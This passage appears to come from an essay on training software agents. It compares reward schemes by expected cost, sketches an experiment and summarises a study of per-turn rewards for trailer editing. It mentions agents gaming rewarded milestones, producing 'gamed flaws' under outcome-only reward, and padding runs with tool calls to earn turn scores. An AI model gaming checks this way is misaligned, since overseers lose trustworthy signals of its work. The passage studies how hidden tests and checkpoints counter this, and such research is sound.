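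The table favors unrewarded checkpoints unfairly, because only that scheme includes a hidden final test. If the company added the test to each of the other schemes for $30,000, and the test found 80 percent of the remaining flaws and reduced gamed flaws under outcome-only reward to 5 percent, the expected costs would be $169,000 for approval of steps, $154,000 for milestone reward and $138,000 for outcome-only reward. The hidden test therefore accounts for $72,000 of the $108,000 difference between outcome-only reward and unrewarded checkpoints, and the weekly checks account for the other $36,000.

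Rewarding milestones becomes the better choice if the reward does not make them unreliable as checks. If the weekly checks are so hard to game that they still find 60 percent of flaws and only 5 percent of projects contain gamed work, milestone rewards combined with the hidden final test cost about $94,000, compared with $102,000 for unrewarded checkpoints. Computer-checked proofs are nearly this hard to game. A payments company might have similarly reliable checks for account balances, which a script can compare exactly with the old system, but not for the design of the refund process.

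Other assumptions can also change the choice. If the company writes poor tests, so that the unrewarded checkpoints find 20 percent of flaws and the hidden test finds 50 percent of the rest, the cost of using them rises to $197,000, and approval of steps becomes the cheapest scheme at $175,000. If a flaw after launch costs less than about $286,000 instead of $1 million, outcome-only reward is the cheapest scheme in the original table, because extra supervision costs more than it saves. A flaw might cost that little in an internal reporting tool, but hardly in a system that charges customers.

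### The experiment that would decide it

An experiment could estimate these probabilities. Researchers would randomly assign identical copies of one model to train under the four schemes, giving each copy the same large software tasks and computing budget. They would then score the results on integration tests that no scheme had used for reward. The *SpecBench* gap would be a suitable measure, but the benchmark compares existing agents and does not vary their training.

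Unrewarded checkpoints don't change the training reward, so the group that has them differs from the outcome-only group in just two ways. It has a hidden final test, and its overseer can stop or correct a run. Researchers would need a fifth group, with a hidden final test but no checkpoints, to separate the effects of these two differences. They should also save the work in every group each week and score the saved versions afterward, which would show when each flaw entered the work and whether the milestones had given any warning.

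Each scheme would need several training runs, because one model can turn out better than another by luck. If the final scores of identically trained models have a standard deviation of five percentage points, researchers would need about 16 runs per scheme for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two schemes. Five groups would therefore require 80 runs. If each run required 1,000 attempts at four-week tasks, the experiment would use 320,000 agent-weeks. A realistic version would have to use tasks that take hours, which would leave some doubt about whether the results apply to longer projects.

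No published study appears to have run this experiment in full. The closest is *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026), which trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter model to edit movie trailers. The model practiced on 716 tasks, then attempted 81 tasks from unseen films four times each. One copy learned only from scores for its finished work. Two others also received a score for each turn from another language model. The weight of these turn scores stayed fixed for one copy and fell to zero partway through training for the other.

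| Training reward | Overall score | Score on the longest tasks | Runs cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Finished work only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Finished work plus turns, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Finished work plus turns, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

When the turn scores had a fixed weight, they kept rising after the scores for finished work had begun to fall. The model made three times as many tool calls as the one trained only on finished work, and nearly half of its runs used up their budget. It resembled a contractor that keeps holding reviews and never delivers. But turn scores helped on the longest tasks even at a fixed weight, and helped more when the developers phased them out. This suggests rewarding the payments agent for milestones early in training, when it rarely finishes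 a migration, then ending the reward and keeping the milestones as checks.

The trailer study supports that compromise only weakly. It compared one final model per scheme, so luck could explain some of the differences. For the longest tasks, language models judged the finished work, which is less reliable than running integration tests on software. The study also didn't test the scheme that does best in the payments example, in which an overseer can use checkpoints to stop or correct a run but the agent isn't rewarded for passing them.
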